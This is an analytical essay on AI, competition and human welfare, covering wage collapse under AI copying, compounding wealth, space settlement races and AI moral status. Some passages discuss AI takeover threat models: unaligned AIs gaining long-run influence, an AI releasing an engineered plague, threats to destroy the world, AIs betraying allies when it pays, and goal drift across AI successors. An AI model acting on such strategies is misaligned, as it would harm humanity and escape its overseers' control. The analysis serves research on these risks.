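| Cheating is possible, so agents need norms against it | AIs might read each other's thoughts, which would make cheating nearly impossible and the norms unnecessary |
| Agents meet repeatedly and remember who cheated | AIs would probably have better memories, but they could also merge, and there would be fewer separate agents to hold a reputation |
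| Agents can communicate well | AIs would probably do this far better than humans |
| Agents cannot calculate every consequence, so they rely on rules such as "do not steal" | A powerful enough AI could work out case by case when betrayal pays |

Several of these differences would preserve cooperation or even strengthen it. AIs that can read each other's thoughts might trade more peacefully than humans ever have, without needing loyalty or forgiveness.

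Readers of the transcript focused on this gap. One distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting friendly for some other purpose. Friendly behaviour that is only a means to something else ends as soon as it stops being useful. For example, the reader used one type of appointment calendar for five years, then dropped it when somebody suggested a better one. An AI whose friendliness was like that would turn on its allies once betrayal served it better, and even while it cooperated there would be no friendship for anyone to value.

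Another reader accepts that machines might develop trust, reputations and something like affection, but sees no reason why these would extend to humans or even to conscious machines. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. Another comment notes that human kindness developed mostly among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is less encouraging. In a reply that appears to be his own, Millidge largely accepts the criticism, saying that competition can produce goodness and once did, but that the resulting cooperation need not include humans.

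Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose talk separated labour from goals, gives another reason not to take comfort from evolution's record. In Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, he imagines a small fish that gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish may be glad that the process produced it, but it would be foolish to help create a big fish that would eat it in turn. The human past shows that severe competition can leave room for love. But that competition was among creatures that could not copy, merge or edit themselves, and removing those limits changes which traits competition can favour.

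### Do present AI systems have moral value?

The arguments so far concern minds that do not exist yet, but part of the question is already practical if some current AI systems are conscious. Carlsmith thinks a digital mind could in principle be conscious. He imagines you discovering that your brain is a computer made of gold, which someone then rebuilds in silver to run exactly the same program. The silver version would behave as you do. It would also report its experiences for the same reasons you do, because no step of the program depends on what the computer is made of. If you are conscious, it would be odd to deny that the silver version is too.

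Carlsmith warns that real brains may not fit this picture, because the brain may not be a program that other materials could run. Living cells depend on particular molecules, such as the ATP that carries their energy, and it may be physically impossible to replace a brain's parts one by one without changing how it works. Sceptics also say that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, so a simulated brain might not feel anything. Carlsmith thinks enthusiasts dismiss this too quickly, but he finds the positive arguments that only biology can be conscious much weaker.

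Even if he is right, the argument supports uploads far better than present AI systems. An upload would copy the organisation of a brain that was certainly conscious, whereas a language model learns to produce humanlike sentences without copying a brain. Its statements about its own consciousness are poor evidence, because it learned from text in which people describe their feelings, and its makers trained it how to talk about itself. Researchers can look at its internal structure instead. According to global workspace theory, for example, a brain becomes conscious of something when a central hub broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Engineers could look for such a hub in an AI, but finding one would persuade only those who accept the theory. No agreed test exists, and there is little evidence for a confident answer either way.

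The uncertainty matters more because of the number of systems involved. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. He cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a large language model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A brain would need about 16,000 years to perform that many, which he rounds to 10,000. A million such training runs a year would involve at least as much computation as all living human brains. He also cites an estimate that four million Nvidia processors of the H100 class or equivalent are installed, each performing roughly as many operations per second as a brain.

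These figures measure operations, not experiences. A chip that renders a film or predicts the weather performs just as many, and few people think it suffers. But if some AI systems do have experiences, they could soon outnumber people. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both building systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

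### If the new workers matter

If AI workers are conscious and live well, those who produce wealth still have lives that matter, but they are now AIs instead of humans.

Hanson is comfortable with that exchange. Econlib (2016) published his scores for possible futures, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to a world where humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of ems with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans became extinct a year after that, he lowered the score only to 4.9. Caplan remarked that this was what he had expected and feared. Someone who shares Hanson's view of ems but also thinks that existing people have a special claim to go on living would score the last two futures much further apart.

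Conscious workers could also live badly. The link would then survive only in the form it took on the sugar plantations. That would be worse than an economy of unconscious machines, which would harm none of its workers. According to the reading guide, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raises the possibility that the welfare of AI workers would matter more than that of humans because there would be so many more of them.

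None of this makes humans safer, because an employer who has to keep an AI running has no need to feed a person. But it does change how to count the surplus. In the earlier island example, 2,500 machines used 2,500 units of output for upkeep, and the landowners received another 2,500, enough to feed 500 people. If the machines feel nothing, their upkeep is a cost like fuel, and only the landowners' share can support lives that matter. If they are conscious and their lives are good, the upkeep already supports 2,500 such lives, and the 500 humans are no longer the only ones with a moral claim on the landowners' share.

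## Can agents that spend on what they value keep pace with agents that only grow?

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of the income on things worth having for their own sake, so that owner's wealth grows at 9 percent. With continuous compounding, where income starts earning more income at once, their fortunes develop like this:

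| Years | Reinvests everything | Spends a tenth of income | Second fortune as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 8,100 | 37% |
| 500 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7% |

After a century, the spender is eight thousand times richer than when it started but has still fallen far behind the agent that only grows. This is the milder of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted, in which an agent loses share without dying out.

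If an owner earns a return *r* and spends a fraction *s* of it, their wealth after *t* years is e^(−*srt*) times that of someone who started with the same amount and reinvested everything. This ratio equals *G*^(−*s*), where *G* is the factor by which the reinvestor's wealth has grown, so the gap depends on total growth. An owner who spends 10 percent of their return has half as much as the reinvestor after a thousandfold expansion, and 13 percent as much after a billionfold expansion. The spender therefore keeps up much better if growth has a limit, and growth in physical resources must have one. A gram of matter growing at a continuously compounded 10 percent a year would outweigh the Earth after about 640 years.

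The spender could also avoid the gap altogether by reinvesting everything until growth is over and only then starting to spend.

### Growing first and spending later

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman applies this idea to space settlement. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with many people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare or even cause suffering. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the farthest galaxies accessible to them, and start living well only then.

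The Eudaimonians' handicap is that they have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman assumes that both sides would use von Neumann probes, machines that fly to a star, build copies of themselves and send the copies onwards. Each probe needs an AI, star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add one part in a billion to that data. Fuel, engines and factory equipment would weigh far more than the data, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more.

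These figures are guesses about machines that nobody has designed, but they could be badly wrong without changing the result. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and the Eudaimonians head away from the Locusts. If the Locusts are faster by one part in a trillion, they must travel 10 trillion light-years to catch up. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable, so both civilisations would reach that limit long before the Locusts caught up. The Eudaimonians would still be ahead there even if their handicap were a hundred times larger. If there were no such limit, even the smallest handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround them.

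The instructions also have to survive billions of years of copying. Animals pass on errors in every generation, and selection acts on those errors. Computers can compare spare copies and use error-correcting codes, which add digits that let a machine detect and repair damage. Shulman therefore expects harmful mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. Selection may also have few generations to act on, since *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes settlement by a small number of very long jumps.

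Hanson, who has written about the same kind of race, agreed in a comment on Shulman's post, provided that the Eudaimonians first compete as hard as everyone else and use a place for living only once it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the competition there. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience.

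His reply works for a probe that nobody can recall, but a fund on Earth has living beneficiaries who can decide to spend the money. Each may also leave the saving to the others. Bostrom points out that a million people might all want good lives to exist in the distant future, yet all spend their money on something else because each knows that their own savings would make almost no difference.

### When is it safe to stop competing?

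Putting off spending is pointless if a rival can take the savings. One reader of Shulman's post objected that if settlers cannot defend a star system efficiently, they will have to put everything they have into weapons to survive, and will never get to spend on what they value. Hanson (2008) had argued that even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would require. He added that an attacker might have enough resources to build weapons that could destroy a settlement from far away. Such an attacker could not use these weapons to capture the settlement but could still threaten it.

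Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence has the advantage in space. A reader of his talk thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that it does, and so expects unrestrained competition with Locusts to reduce the future's value by roughly a fifth. The same reader worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Owning most of the universe would not protect against this if an agent with few resources could set it off.

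Bostrom doubts that the less efficient side would necessarily die out, as it might among plants or animals, even in open war. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they will never leave an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place in the winning coalition and be safe permanently. Others would be on the losing side, and the war would waste a great deal.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a historical example of a strong defence. Farming spread across the continents even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, because the same land could support more of them. As long as farmers had no ships that could reach the Andaman Islands, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers there, and they survived and kept their way of life without competing.

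Assadi names two other things that could free people from competition, a world government and strong coordination among many powers. If one of the three is necessary, the chance that competition will decide the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who puts all three at 50 percent should accept a chance of at least one in eight, provided that humanity does not die out first. Assadi does not offer his own estimate. He wants to show how confident a person has to be about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

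### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's argument also applies to competition on Earth. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that someone who wants a universe full of happy people has the same reasons to survive and gather resources as someone who wants it full of copies of themselves. Selection would then favour patient agents, whatever they plan to do in the end. Investors who are willing to wait earn more and eventually own most of the wealth.

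Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked like this so far. Animals, including humans, seldom plan far ahead, so those that multiply have immediate urges to do things that happen to help them reproduce. Parents also cannot choose what their children will want. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, because it can expand only by hiring people, whose own goals gradually shift its aims back towards what most people want. Machines that plan ahead and pass on their goals accurately would have neither problem.

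Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, made the idea more exact. The assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally large group of humans has a similar plan that gains them about as much influence, which they can decide how to use later. Humans "steal" a strategy by copying it, for example by making the same investments and keeping the returns. Suppose unaligned AIs hold 1 percent of the world's resources and humans hold 99 percent. In an argument Christiano takes from Jessica Taylor, the humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AIs' group and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, all 100 groups end up with equal shares, so humans keep 99 percent.

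Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a starting point, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people might not manage to build AIs that pursue human goals, in which case the best plans would be useless to them. The assumption could also fail because of threats. A group with 1 percent of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the majority would gain nothing by making the same threat. An AI that wants only paperclips could also release an engineered plague that kills people but leaves its computers unharmed. Christiano notes that humans could have a similar advantage, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that humans may be able to live without.

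The failure most relevant to human spending occurs when AIs devote a larger share of their resources to long-run influence than humans do. Suppose AIs hold 1 unit of resources and devote all of it to influence, while humans hold 99 units and devote only 9.9. The AIs' share of influence then rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that a majority could win some of it back by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value if people would have chosen, after more thought, to save more.

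Whether the loss happens only once depends on how people save. If they put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and never withdraw from it, the fund keeps pace with the AIs indefinitely. If they spend a fixed share of each year's returns from all their wealth, they are like the second owner in the table, and the gap widens for as long as growth continues.

### Goals that change from one successor to the next

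A saver who waits for centuries also needs whoever controls the wealth at the end to share the saver's goals. Error-correcting codes protect a stored goal from copying mistakes, but Bostrom points out that minds can change in other ways. An upload that learns, adds a new ability or borrows a module from another mind may come to want something different, even if every copy was perfect. Preventing all such changes might require a ban on experimentation and self-improvement, and he does not want to live in a society with such a ban. As a partial remedy, he suggests that an upload could copy itself before a major change and give the copy the power to reverse it. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that their owners might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

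Such precautions take time and money. Carlsmith notes that an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip them. Suppose two AI systems each need eleven months to design a successor twice as productive as themselves. One puts its successor to work at once, while the other spends another month checking that the successor shares its goals. After eleven years, the careless line has completed twelve generations and the careful one eleven, so the careless line is twice as productive. If both lines kept doubling at these rates for 110 years, the careless line would be about a thousand times as productive as the careful one.

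The careful system cannot copy this strategy without risking the goals it was saving for. The careless system probably won't achieve its original goals either, unless it only wanted powerful successors. Over many generations, competition could therefore favour agents that only want powerful successors, even if none did at the start.

How serious this is depends on how long rapid improvement lasts. Once there is little left to invent, a month of checking barely sets an agent back, and careful agents that have kept enough resources can hold on to their goals from then on. Carelessness is also risky, because a successor with unexpected goals may work badly with its predecessor's allies or turn against them.

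Drift is not always a loss, either. Christiano is about ten times less worried by changes across human generations than by other kinds of drift. Present people owe their goals to ancestors who made way for them, and he sees reason to do the same for the next generation. He is much less sure when that sympathy should extend to AIs.

### Rivals that like what everyone else regrets

Carlsmith separates several worries that people often confuse. He is certain that humans will be unable to compete as workers in the long run, but thinks this alone would not stop AIs from serving human goals. Giving an AI good goals may take more resources than giving it something easy to measure, such as clicks, and he accepts that technical research might remove the difference. His talk is about what could still go wrong even then.

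One remaining danger is competition that leaves everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money elsewhere, and two civilisations racing to reach unclaimed territory would both prefer to burn fewer resources on the way. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because everyone involved gains from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to enforce. But an agreement cannot help against a Locust, which in Carlsmith's version wants to consume resources as fast as possible. There is nothing to offer it in exchange for slowing down, whereas an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to save a galaxy's resources for making them.

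Carlsmith's Locusts are more dangerous than Shulman's because he supposes they might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, while Shulman's are faster only because they carry slightly less data. With a 1 percent speed advantage and the same 10-light-year gap at the start, Carlsmith's Locusts would catch up after about 1,000 light-years, a small part of the distance across the Milky Way. Shulman had already considered such waste. He expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, wherever the extra speed would gain them more than they burned, and to stop as the unclaimed territory ran out. The Eudaimonians would then keep the last galaxies they reached, but they would have less left to enjoy than if they had faced no Locusts. How much less depends on physics and engineering that nobody yet knows.

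Other differences in goals could matter before space travel does. Carlsmith mentions agents that refuse to lie or steal, that reject profitable methods because they cause suffering, or that stop to think about whether their goals are right. A rival without such scruples can do everything they do and more. As the earlier game of repeated trades showed, honest traders often prosper, but only where cheats are likely to meet their victims again.

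Carlsmith admits that his argument has an unfair advantage because he can choose the rival from all possible sets of goals. Some possible rival will almost always have an edge, but real competition may never produce it. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to prevent Locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful. Such limits frighten him too, because anyone strong enough to enforce them could also impose tyranny or halt progress.

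### People who have to eat now

Living humans cannot simply copy the Eudaimonians, because they would starve long before the time came to spend. Christiano considers putting people into cold storage and reviving them later, although nobody has yet revived a frozen human. He thinks this could work in an extreme case, but he expects it will almost certainly be unnecessary and that most people would be very unhappy in a world that required it.

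Patience may also shift wealth to owners who care little about people alive today. Christiano predicts in his earlier essay that wishes about one's own near future will gradually lose influence to wishes about the very long run. He welcomes this because he thinks people's long-run wishes are mostly altruistic. But an altruist willing to wait a billion years for happy civilisations might see feeding eight billion people in the meantime as an expense that slows growth.

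Fortunately, that expense is a roughly fixed amount, whereas the spender in the table consumes a fixed share of a growing income. If someone starts with wealth *W*₀, earns a return *r* and spends a constant amount *c* each year, their wealth after *t* years is

W(t) = (W₀ − c/r) e^(rt) + c/r

A person with $1 million who earns 10 percent a year and spends $20,000 a year can cover that spending forever with the returns on $200,000. The other $800,000 grows at the full 10 percent. Over time, their wealth settles at about 80 percent of that of someone who started with the same amount and reinvested everything. A person with the same return and spending, but less than $200,000 and no other income, would eventually run out of money.

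The calculation assumes that the cost of living stays the same, but it could rise if machines compete with farms for land and energy. If living costs rose by 10 percent a year, the same rate the fortune earns, the million dollars would be gone after 50 years, even if its owner never consumed more than at the start.

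## When would competition push human wages below the cost of living?

Most people own too little to live on the returns, so they depend on their wages. On the island, a worker's wage was roughly what one more worker added to the harvest. An employer will not pay a worker more than the firm would lose if that worker left, and an employer who pays much less will lose workers to rivals.

### How copying lowers wages

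Take an economy whose output is the square root of labour times land:

Y = √(L × T)

Land, T, is fixed at 1. This is the island from the earlier example in smaller units. One more worker adds about

w = ½ √(T / L)

and that is the wage.

| Workers | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005 |

Suppose a human needs 0.05 to live, so an all-human workforce settles at 100 workers. If AIs can do the same work at a running cost of 0.005, their owners will keep copying them until there are 10,000 workers and the last one adds only 0.005 to output. Total output is then ten times higher, but a human worker's wage has fallen from 0.05 to 0.005, a tenth of what the human needs to live.

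When all workers are human, wages eventually stop falling because hungry people die or have fewer children, which makes labour scarcer. In an Epoch AI essay on wages below subsistence, Matthew Barnett points out that this limit disappears once AIs can replace the missing workers. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which he expects to be lower than the human cost of living. Even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, an AI that never tired or lost concentration would produce more from the same energy.

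With uploads, the workers themselves might decide whether to make copies. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who will agree to be copied if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. The copy could borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. If nobody stops her, she keeps making copies until pay for contract lawyers falls close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then, a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her.

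Hanson later told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would fall to the cost of renting and running its hardware, plus its share of the training costs and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and a million copies share that training, each copy has to earn back one dollar, while a human law graduate has to earn back the whole cost.

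People and AIs need not be equally productive. If one person does the work of λ AIs, competition holds the person's wage to λ times an AI's running cost. Human wages then fall below the cost of living when

λ × (running cost of an AI) < (running cost of a human)

In the worked economy, people could still live on their wages if each did the work of at least ten AIs.

### What runs short as AIs multiply

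Barnett starts from a standard formula for output, known as the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ

where A is technology, L labour and K capital, and the exponents are positive and add up to no more than 1. The wage is then

w = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ

More workers lower the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. Barnett worries that, in the short run, AIs might multiply much faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a vast effort and a slow permitting process. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour with everything else unchanged cuts the wage to 16 percent of its former level. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls only to 40 percent.

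AIs can also build factories. If capital eventually grows a hundredfold too, the wage returns to where it started. Barnett explains this by imagining a second Earth with an exact copy of every worker, tool and field. It would produce as much as the first, and its workers would earn the same.

Investors can make more tools but not more fields, so Barnett adds land to the formula with an exponent *c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *x*, while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *x*⁻ᶜ. In the worked economy *c* is one half, so a hundredfold expansion of labour and capital cuts the wage to a tenth. If *c* is only 0.1, the same cut requires a ten-billionfold expansion.

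The square-root example may therefore make the collapse look far too quick. But the Cobb–Douglas formula could also make it look too slow, because it assumes that producers can always make up for scarce land with more machines and labour. If growing a person's food requires a minimum area of land, or a computation requires a minimum amount of energy, the shortage gets worse as AIs multiply. Barnett describes an extreme case in which computers take up so much of the solar system's land that a human worker can't earn enough to buy food.

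### Whether progress can keep ahead

Better technology could offset this downward pressure on wages. Each time labour and capital double, technology has to improve by 41 percent to hold the wage steady if *c* is 0.5, but by only 7 percent if *c* is 0.1. Barnett thinks AIs may well speed up research enough to keep wages stable or rising for many years after they can do every job.

He doesn't expect it to last. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once there is little left to invent, copying can catch up with productivity growth. In the worked example, doubling the level of technology raises the wage from 0.005 to 0.01, but the number of AIs then grows from 10,000 to 40,000, which brings the wage back to 0.005. Better ploughs had the same effect on the island,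 except that the human population took a generation to grow.

Korinek writes the output of a fully automated economy as

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. Adding M to L makes human work exactly as scarce as machine work. Someone might object that AI is a kind of capital, and that more capital has raised wages for two centuries. But a loom or a lorry raised the value of the people who operated it, and machines of type M need no operator.

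Rising wages in the next few years would be weak evidence that wages will stay high, and a sudden fall would not prove that they will stay low. Korinek describes four simulations he ran with Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. If there is always a more complex task left for people, wages can rise indefinitely along with output. If there is a most complex task and machines can do it within 20 years, wages rise at first, then collapse before full automation. If that takes only five years, the collapse begins in the third year. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse, but some tasks remain for people, and wages recover as capital accumulates. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* found a similar rise and fall with a simpler model.

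In January 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had a one-in-three chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance of falling below it within 100. These guesses concern only wages, and they are personal judgements that do not follow from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AIs with management.

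### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists would reply that people will always have something to sell. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would, so even someone who is worse than an AI at everything has a comparative advantage in some task. This guarantees that there are gains from trade, but, as with the horses, it doesn't guarantee that workers will earn enough to live on.

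In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026, first published in March 2024), the economics writer Noah Smith makes the best case that comparative advantage could still keep human wages high. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but points out that computing power is limited at any given time and that people can work without using any. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 an hour if the AI works as a doctor and $2,000 an hour if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Although the AI is five times better at medicine, it makes sense to leave that work to the human, because moving the AI out of engineering would lose $2,000 to gain $1,000.

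Smith denies that cheaper computing would undermine this. He argues that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it from its best use would mean giving up more and more value. If output per person reached $10 million, he adds, rich customers would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

His conclusion depends on that $2,000. Suppose manufacturers make so many chips that the best remaining use of an hour's computing is worth only $5. Companies will then offer AI appointments until the last one is worth $5. A human appointment is a fifth as useful, so it will be worth $1. The human doctor still has a comparative advantage and gains from trade, but earns $1 an hour.

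Smith concedes much of this. His argument depends on AI facing a limit that people don't, but both need energy and land. If turning energy into computing power were easy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops may have made worse. He doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because chip factories have become exponentially more expensive while energy prices have changed little. Even so, his 2026 introduction calls for laws to keep data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need, so his case for high wages now depends partly on governments passing such laws.

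### Wages tied to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, develops the idea of scarce computing power into a full model. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and logistics as examples. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, supplementary. In the model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people did one of these tasks, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold back the whole economy.

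A person who does bottleneck work then earns

wage = (value of a unit of computing power) × (units needed to reproduce the person's work)

Supplementary work that remains in human hands pays less than the computing power needed to replace it, because otherwise someone would automate it.

Restrepo shows that total wages in his model cannot fall below their level before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they did before AI. The move cannot increase total output in a competitive economy that already gets the most from its resources, so the workers must have been contributing at least that much outside the zone. Their wages equal that contribution, so their wages are at least as high as before AI. Individual groups can still lose, and people whose last scarce skill becomes automatable may see their pay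 drop suddenly.

Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for them. In the worked example, the arrival of 10,000 AIs raises the rent on land tenfold, and a group that wanted to farm by hand would have to pay it. Restrepo expects the loss to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

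Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, puts recent prices into a similar formula. Where an AI can fully replace a person, the hourly wage can be no higher than

λ × k × r

where *r* is the rent of a chip for an hour, *k* is the number of chip-hours an AI needs for an hour's work, and λ is again how many AIs it takes to match one person. Zhu assumes that an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour and that a frontier model needs one chip-hour for each hour of work. If the model and the person are equally productive, the ceiling is $2 an hour. Other assumptions give anything from 5 cents, for a small model on a simple task, to $10. Professional salaries are nowhere near this low, presumably because most jobs still include things that AI does worse or that employers have not yet handed over.

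Zhu expects the ceiling to fall as better software reduces *k*. That holds if chip rents stay the same, but in Restrepo's model they would rise. If better software halved the computing needed for every task, each chip would do twice as much work and rent for twice as much, so the ceiling would not change. This is a precise version of Smith's argument, and it works as long as computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs. If land is fixed, each extra unit of work is worth less than the last. In the worked economy, doubling the total work done by people and machines lowers the pay per unit of work by 29 percent.

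### Work that AI replaces only in part

Human wages hold up better if AI is an imperfect substitute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily buyers switch from one kind of labour to another when their relative price changes. In the more general version of Zhu's model,

human wage = constant × cost of AI labour × (AI labour / human labour)^(1/σ)

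Suppose AI labour becomes ten times cheaper and a hundred times more plentiful relative to human labour. If σ is 1, the human wage rises tenfold, because plentiful AI makes the human contribution more valuable. If σ is 2, the wage stays the same. If σ is 10, it falls by 84 percent, nearly as much as the 90 percent fall in the cost of AI labour.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds that AI raises wages unless this elasticity is well above standard estimates. But those estimates come from a time when machines still needed people to work alongside them. They may hold for the next few years, but may not hold in an economy where machines can do the whole job.

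Over a few years, even rapid automation can benefit many workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 percent higher. In standard models of this kind, workers receive all the gains in the long run, because investors can always build more machines and competition among them keeps the return on capital at its usual level. That result holds only if some work still requires people, and the paper's model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

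*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI (2026)* separates workers whom AI can replace from those who supply something that automated production still needs. In its model, the replaceable workers end up building AI, while the others remain in final production, where their work complements the machines. A high average wage therefore might not protect the workers AI can replace.

People can also lose well-paid work while they are still better at it than AIs. In a model from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), humans keep their advantage in skill, but AIs become better at coordinating with each other. Once AIs coordinate well enough, an AI firm's output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, while adding humans would make coordination harder. Large AI firms then undercut the small human ones and drive them out of business. Human wages fall to whatever people could get elsewhere, because the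 employers that paid them a premium are gone.

The last protection for human wages is customers who want a person to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards the "relational sector", his term for goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium shrank dramatically when AI had helped to make the product, because people assumed anyone could reproduce it.

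The experiments show that people will pay for exclusivity, which human work can provide, but not that there would be enough such work for billions of people. The work also becomes less exclusive as more people offer it. Restrepo also doubts that people would still prefer a human no matter how good the alternative became. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

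The customers would also need money from somewhere other than human wages. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects people who work well with smart machines to become extremely rich and to employ many others as, in effect, personal servants. In the worked example, landowners receive the half of output that does not go to labour, which is 50 units once the AIs have arrived. If they spent a tenth of that, or 5 units, on human company, care and performance, they could pay 100 people the 0.05 they each need. If 1,000 people competed for the same 5 units, they would earn 0.005 each, no more than each AI does.

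## What surplus remains in a competitive equilibrium, and who gets it?

Even if workers earn only their running costs and firms make no profit, landlords can still receive a surplus. Many people overlook this and assume that a world of freely copied AIs would be too competitive to have a surplus for humans or anyone else to live on. In the worked example, landlords receive half of the output both before and after the AIs arrive, and the output afterwards is ten times larger.

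### Why competition raises rents

Land earns what one more unit of it would add to output, just as a worker does. With Y = √(L × T), that is

rent per unit of land = ½ √(L / T)

This is the wage formula with labour and land swapped, so adding workers lowers wages and raises rents.

| | 100 human workers | 10,000 AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 100 |
| Wage per worker | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total wages | 5 | 50 |
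| Total rent | 5 | 50 |

Like the farming company on the island, a firm that leases all this land ends up with no profit, because rivals bid the rent up to 50. If it paid only 40 a year, it would keep 10 as profit, and a rival would offer 45 for the same lease.

So far, a person's cost of living has been 0.05 units of the economy's only good. Suppose instead that a person needs a thousandth of the land to grow food. Before the AIs arrive, that plot rents for 0.005 a year, and a worker who earns 0.05 can rent ten of them. Afterwards the plot rents for 0.05 and the worker earns 0.005, enough for a tenth of a plot, so the same work rents a hundredth as much land. Someone who owns a plot can still grow their food on it, unless a tax based on its market value forces them to sell.

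The example also shows a limit to how much growth can help people. With 50 units instead of 5, the landlords can buy ten times as much of anything the AIs can make, but no additional land. Each person needs a thousandth of the land for food, so all the land feeds 1,000 people in both cases.

### Landlords before the Industrial Revolution

England went through the same process several times, with people instead of AIs. *The Malthusian Economy*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compares English land rents with population from 1275 to 1800. Both fell in the first half of that period, which includes the Black Death, then rose until near the end, when the Industrial Revolution had already begun. The example economy behaves similarly. If a plague kills half of the 100 workers, the wage rises from 0.05 to 0.07 and total rent falls from 5 to 3.5. Copying AIs adds workers, which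 lowers the wage and raises total rent.

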